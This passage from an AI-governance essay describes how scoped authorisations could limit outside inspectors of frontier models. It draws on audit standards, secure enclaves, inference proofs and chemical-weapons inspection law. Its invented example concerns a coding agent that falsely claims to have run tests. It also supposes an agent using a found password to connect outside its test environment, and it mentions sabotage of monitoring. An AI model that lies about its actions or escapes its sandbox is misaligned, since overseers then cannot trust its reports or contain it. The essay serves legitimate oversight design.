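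Kerr's proposal for computer searches also restricts use, but mainly to protect the person whose files the police have copied, whereas this restriction protects the evidence itself. The developer could still block a dangerous action, stop a test, investigate an alert or delay a release. Using a monitor's verdicts in the training reward would require a separate decision by someone who had considered what the developer might no longer be able to see afterwards.

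### What internal auditors may see

Somebody has to check that the developer follows such a rule. This could be an internal auditor, who works for the company or under contract to it but reports to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that under professional standards, these auditors should have unrestricted access to all the data, records, systems, property and staff they need for their work. The access still depends on what the audit is for, so "unrestricted" is a little misleading. The board approves a plan of what the auditors will review, based on a risk assessment that the auditors should repeat at least once a year.

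Auditors need such broad access because they can't vouch for what they haven't been able to test. Gomez and colleagues divide the information into four types.

| Type | Examples | What auditors lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, safety policies | A sound audit plan and a clear view of who is responsible |
| Procedural | Internal procedures, system documentation | The ability to judge whether safeguards are well designed |
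| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Evidence that staff follow the procedures in practice |
| Technical | Weights, logs, test results, training procedures | Any real assurance about the model, and much of it about the systems around it |

Equifax, an American credit agency, shows why documents aren't enough. It had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it didn't fix known security flaws, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

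Gomez and colleagues suggest tiered access, secure workspaces, time limits and monitoring of auditors' sessions to keep technical information from leaking. If a company still can't provide technical access safely, they want the auditors to state that they can offer only limited assurance. Employees have the advantage of working inside the company's existing security systems, but outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. Gomez and colleagues therefore favour a chief auditor inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. They also warn against letting staff audit safeguards they recently helped to design.

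An auditor could look for the two kinds of failure that Anthropic and OpenAI discovered late. To check whether a model's reasoning had leaked into its reward, the auditor would need the training code and a record of what the graders saw. To find out why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on June 27, the auditor would need to read the alert and the investigation notes and talk to whoever made the decision.

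## What would a scoped authorisation for a model contain?

A scoped authorisation for a model would specify files, tests and amounts of data, much as a search warrant specifies an address and the things officers may seize. No court or regulator appears to have issued one, so the developer and numbers in this example are invented. Users of Northgate 3, a coding agent made by Northgate, complain that it reports running software tests it never ran. An outside evaluator wants to know whether the agent lies to users about its own actions. A statute requires Northgate to cooperate if a neutral panel approves.

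| Term | What the panel approves |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Three panel members who work for neither Northgate nor the evaluator |
| Inspectors | Four named employees of one accredited evaluator |
| Question | How often does Northgate 3 claim to have done something it has not done, and does it have the correct information when it makes the claim? |
| Reason | 31 complaints in two months; in nine of them, the user's own logs show that no test ran |
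| Checkpoints | The released model and two earlier checkpoints, from before and after it learned to use tools, each identified by its hash |
| Layers | Activations from three layers, about 50%, 75% and 97% of the way through the network |
| Transcripts | 3,000 new test sessions on different tasks, with chains of thought; up to 250 real sessions without personal details |
| Permitted methods | Setting tasks, adding pressure such as deadlines and broken tools, starting the model's reply for it, training small probes |
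| Forbidden methods | Copying weights, retraining the model, changing its activations, testing for other dangers |
| Duration | 30 working days, on Northgate's machines |
| Logging | Every prompt, setting, probe and result goes into a log that neither side can alter; the panel's staff read a random sample each week |
| Retention | Northgate deletes the activations ten days after the final report, but keeps the checkpoints for three years; the panel keeps the log for as long |
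| Use of findings | Repairing the fault and enforcing the duty not to deceive users; no commercial use; Northgate may not train the model against the inspectors' probes |
| Final report | To Northgate and the panel within 15 working days, with a public version 30 days later; the panel decides disputes over redactions |

The question asks separately whether a claim was false and whether it was a lie because the two parts need different access. Command logs can show that a claim was false, but the inspectors need probes to judge whether it was a lie. The example includes earlier layers as well as the late one that helped Goyal and colleagues most, because studies have found lies easiest to detect at different layers. The inspectors would also have to file their probes' training examples with the panel, since those examples determine which lies a probe can detect.

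The panel should decide which rate of false claims matters before choosing the number of test sessions, because a limit on data also limits what inspectors can conclude. If the agent makes false claims in a fraction *p* of sessions, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 sessions without a false claim, the inspectors could say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 1,000 for tasks like the ones they tested. After 100, they could only rule out rates above about 3%.

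For the real sessions, Northgate's own software would compare the agent's claims with its command logs and give the inspectors up to 200 mismatches. It would also give them 50 randomly chosen sessions that seemed to match, so they could check for mismatches the software had missed.

Deleting the activations early costs little, because anyone with the checkpoint and the log can compute them again, apart from small rounding differences.

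### Three unplanned events

On the eighth day, an inspector reads a test transcript in which the agent found a password and used it to connect to a computer outside the test. This has nothing to do with lying to users. A rule on unexpected findings would let the inspector keep the transcript and report it within 24 hours to the panel and a named safety officer at Northgate, if the danger was on a short list. The list might cover escape attempts, sabotage of monitoring, help with mass-casualty weapons and continuing harm to other people. The inspector would need a new authorisation to look for more examples. Granick similarly says that police need at least a second warrant to search seized data for evidence of another crime.

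If the list ended with "any other safety concern", the exception would remove the limit, because almost anything odd in a transcript would qualify. An inspector curious about escape attempts could also leave passwords in tasks that were supposedly about honesty. The log would let the panel check whether each task served the approved question. If a task didn't, Northgate should still have to deal with any danger it revealed, because ignoring a dangerous model would mainly hurt the public, but the regulator shouldn't be able to use that evidence to fine the company.

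On the twelfth day, Northgate replaces its released model with Northgate 3.1. The new file has a different hash, so the authorisation doesn't cover it. A developer could therefore escape any inspection by releasing an update. The inspection report might also be out of date before anyone read it. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true.

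An amendment rule could let the inspectors immediately repeat the approved tests on a model's direct replacement. For anything more, they would ask the panel, which would answer within two working days. They might well need more if, for example, Northgate 3.1 made more false claims than Northgate 3. Apollo Research proposes "training-run assessments" that also examine reward signals, training data and how the developer responded to warning signs, and that material could help explain the increase.

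An authorisation for "Northgate 3 and its successors" amounts to standing access, because developers keep replacing their models. Automatic extension to successors could end on the original closing date and cover no more than two replacements. Amendments can also add up, since each request looks small beside what the panel has already allowed. The panel should ask whether it would have approved the original access and all the amendments together on the first day.

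A scoped authorisation could include an emergency rule for widening access quickly. For example, an inspector might learn late at night that agents working for real users are sending passwords to an unknown server, when the authorisation covers only 250 real sessions and most of the panel is asleep. One panel member on call could approve wider access by telephone. If nobody answered within 30 minutes, the inspector could record the reason and then read whatever live logs were needed to identify and stop the harm. This permission would lapse after 24 hours, and the full panel would review it within two days. American wiretap law similarly lets certain officials authorise an emergency wiretap if they apply for a court order within 48 hours.

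Many AI risks can be made to sound urgent, and an inspector who declares an emergency every night in effect has standing access. The emergency rule should therefore apply only when serious harm is likely before the panel could meet. Later review is a limited check, because reviewers who know that an inspector found something will be reluctant to call the search unjustified. If the inspector writes down the reason beforehand, reviewers can at least see what the inspector knew at the time. Reading the logs can prevent harm only if someone at Northgate is awake and has the authority to pause the agents.

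### Three designs

The example requires permission for each inspection. A legislature could instead have a neutral body approve, every six months, a standing programme that lists the models, tests and materials inspectors may use. The legislature could also give inspectors standing access and rely on strict logs and restrictions on use.

| | Permission for each inspection | Programme approved every six months | Standing access with logs and use restrictions |
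|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints about false claims | Inspectors wait for the panel | Inspectors start at once if the programme includes honesty tests | Inspectors start at once |
| Agent leaves its test environment | Inspectors report it and need new permission to investigate | Inspectors investigate if the programme covers escapes | Inspectors investigate at once |
| New checkpoint | Inspectors repeat approved tests and need an amendment for others | Inspectors test it if the programme defines models by product or capability | Inspectors test it |
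| Emergency at night | On-call approval, or a 24-hour exception | The same, unless the programme already provides for emergencies | Inspectors need no permission |
| How the limit could fail | Emergencies and amendments become routine | The body approves categories so broad that they exclude little | Nobody reads the logs |

The six-month programme suits a changing model best. A neutral body can decide calmly that every new version of a coding agent should face the same honesty tests, and inspectors don't have to return to it whenever Northgate releases an update. But the body never sees the individual queries. Congress adopted a similar design in 2008 for surveillance of foreigners abroad, with a special court reviewing the government's rules on targets and data each year but not approving each target. An opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of intelligence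 data, which audits exposed only after officials had run them.

Standing access is the fastest design in all four situations, but its protections all apply after the inspector has looked. An inspector who uses AI agents could run thousands of queries a day, so whoever checks the logs would face the same overwhelming amount of text as the investigators at OpenAI did. Logs also don't record what an inspector overhears or remembers. If a competitor later adopts one of Northgate's training methods, it may be impossible to prove where the idea came from.

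Requiring permission for each inspection gives Northgate the clearest protection, but it makes inspectors wait. The delay matters little for the complaints, which had built up over two months, and much more for the agent that left its test environment. A programme can shorten the wait for foreseeable problems, but inspectors still have to ask permission to investigate any it doesn't list.

### Enforcing the limits with technology

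On-site rooms and ordinary access controls already work for frontier models. Secure enclaves have worked for a small commercial model, and cryptographic proofs have worked for a large open one. Neither yet supports everything an inspector would want to do with a frontier model.

A secure room keeps files on the developer's premises and devices, as in Transluce's pilot. It can prevent inspectors from taking copies, but they may still remember what they saw. Access software can set more precise limits. It could block a request for a fourth layer, stop after 3,000 sessions, return a probe's score without the activations, and cancel the inspectors' credentials after 30 days. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) includes lingering access among seven security risks from outside evaluation.

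Software of this kind can't judge an inspector's purpose, because the same task, such as one with a hidden password, might test honesty or something else. It could accept only prompts that the panel had approved, but then the inspectors couldn't ask follow-up questions. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would release analytical signals without the weights. Engineers still have to build and test that interface.

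The inspectors must also trust Northgate to connect them to the right model. A secure enclave can reduce that need. It is a protected part of a processor that encrypts the data in its memory, so that even the company running the computer can't read it. The chip also produces a signed hash of the software inside, which lets each side check what will happen to its data before sending any. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using enclaves to tie each test result to an approved version of the test and a hash of the model's weights. Northgate then couldn't substitute version 3.1 without being detected.

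Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used an enclave to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that Google could not see, while the evaluators could not see the weights. Their procedure resembles an authorisation that a machine enforces:

1. Each side checks the signed hash of the enclave's software.
2. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the test, both in encrypted form.
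3. Each side reviews the other's code. It may contain redactions, but the hidden parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
4. The code runs only after both sides approve it, and the results go to whoever they agreed should receive them.

The pilot fell short of this. Parts of Google's code were proprietary, so the evaluators could not check all of it. They also relied on a Google service to sign and verify the report on the enclave's software. The test ran on a single GPU and examined the model's answers, not its activations. Models with trillions of weights would need many connected enclaves, which Trask and colleagues plan to try next. They report that the main obstacles are now legal agreements and code review, because the encryption adds less than 5% computing overhead.

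Requiring both sides' approval is also a problem for oversight, because the developer can then veto any test. For a compulsory inspection, the panel's approval would have to replace Northgate's.

A developer can use a cryptographic proof to show which model produced an answer, without a special enclave. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a kind of fingerprint that doesn't reveal them. It can then attach a mathematical proof to an answer, showing that those weights produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reported that it worked on an open Meta model with 400 billion weights. One Nvidia H100 chip could prove about 110 tokens a second, and proving took 70 to 95 times as much GPU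 time as running the model normally.

That is far too much computation for every customer's question, but an inspection needs far fewer proofs. For 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each, one chip could produce the proofs in about eight hours. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that checking one proof takes about 17 seconds, or about 14 hours for all of them. Agent sessions are usually much longer than 1,024 tokens, so the work would take longer for Northgate 3. Still, a proof could show whether an answer came from the named model.

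*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that existing systems that take this approach produce proofs for a version of the model that uses integer arithmetic, while commercial services use floating-point numbers, and the two can give different answers. Song's alternative checks the arithmetic that the service uses, but the full proofs so far cover only small models. At the default settings, a provider could also replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song also notes that the signed reports from enclaves don't cover Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips.

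Proofs about training are less developed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with up to 13 billion weights, and estimates the computation required by adding up benchmarks of separate operations. The inspectors would therefore have to rely on Northgate's account, or read its records, to learn how the two earlier checkpoints were trained. A proof can confirm that Northgate 3 wrote the words but cannot show whether it was lying.

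### Managed access at chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, involves much the same conflict between inspection and secrecy. International inspectors may visit private factories to verify that nobody is making chemical weapons, but the factories' owners have trade secrets to protect. A member state that suspects another of cheating can also request a "challenge inspection" of almost any site.

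Under the treaty, challenge inspections follow a procedure called managed access. The inspected side may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to testing whether particular chemicals are present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of entering all of them. But if it withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

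Each measure has a rough equivalent for AI models. Inspectors can receive a probe score instead of the activations, as they would receive a yes-or-no chemical test result instead of a full analysis, and they can choose transcripts at random instead of reading them all. The duty to offer an alternative may be the most useful part to copy. If Northgate refused to show activations from a layer, it would have to suggest another way to answer the inspectors' question, such as running their probe itself and proving that it had done so.

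American owners also had Fourth Amendment rights. *Challenging Challenge Inspections* (Hersey and Ventura, 1998) analysed this difficulty, and Congress passed the implementing law the same year. The law, now in the U.S. Code, requires the government to ask for the owner's consent first. The owner may refuse for any reason or none, and the government must then get a warrant, the kind of which depends on the inspection.

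| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant | Administrative | Criminal, based on probable cause |
| Why this site? | Chosen under the treaty's procedures | Evidence of a violation, including the accusing state's reasons |
| What the warrant specifies | Purpose, areas, items and documents, opening and closing dates | The same, plus the data, computers and samples that inspectors may examine or take |
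| Limit on frequency | No more than one a year at many plants | None listed |

A judge must promptly issue the administrative warrant if the government's sworn statement covers every item on a list in the statute. Inspectors may not examine pricing, personnel, research or patent data unless the treaty requires it, and they may not send samples to a laboratory abroad. Congress wrote much of the scope into the statute and left the judge to check the details of each visit. An AI law could likewise list the terms that every authorisation must contain, and require stronger proof for an inspection based on an accusation than for a scheduled test.

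The precedent has weaknesses. Another government's suspicion may not amount to probable cause, so an American owner who refused consent might be able to block a challenge inspection. The president can also refuse any inspection that could threaten national security, and a government that uses frontier models for defence would be tempted to demand the same exception. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so managed access has had little testing in the hardest cases. Probes are also far less reliable at detecting a model's lies than chemists are at detecting banned chemicals.

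### Who should issue it?

A court is the most independent choice, and American magistrates can already approve warrants by telephone. But a judge may not know whether three layers are too many or too few, and usually hears only from the government in a warrant application. The judge could appoint a technical adviser, though this would take longer. Courts also need a legal basis to issue warrants, so they couldn't supervise a voluntary arrangement such as METR's at Anthropic.

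An agency panel could have more expertise. American nuclear law allows licensing boards with one member experienced in legal procedure and two with technical or other relevant qualifications, and an AI regulator could create similar panels. But the panel would belong to the agency that wants the inspection. Fixed terms and separate staff would make it more independent, though a developer could still fairly ask for a judge to hear appeals. Even a panel like this would provide more outside review than Article 92 of the EU's AI Act requires before an inspection.

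An independent board could supervise voluntary evaluations as well as compulsory ones, if developers agreed by contract to follow its decisions. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Its standards would need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could plausibly issue authorisations too. It would need funding that developers couldn't withdraw after an unwelcome decision, and without a statute it could do little about a company that left the scheme.

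All three would need people who understand frontier models and have no stake in the result. Most of those people work for developers or evaluators, or did until recently. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Applying the same rule to panel members would make the panel more trustworthy but shrink an already small pool of candidates.

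The delay might be tolerable. Suppose a panel took five working days to approve an inspection and two to decide each amendment. If the inspectors had to stop work each time, three amendments would bring the total delay to 11 working days, more than a third of a six-week project, but usually they could continue with the tests already approved. Negotiating the terms isn't necessarily faster, as the delay before the Hugging Face investigation shows.
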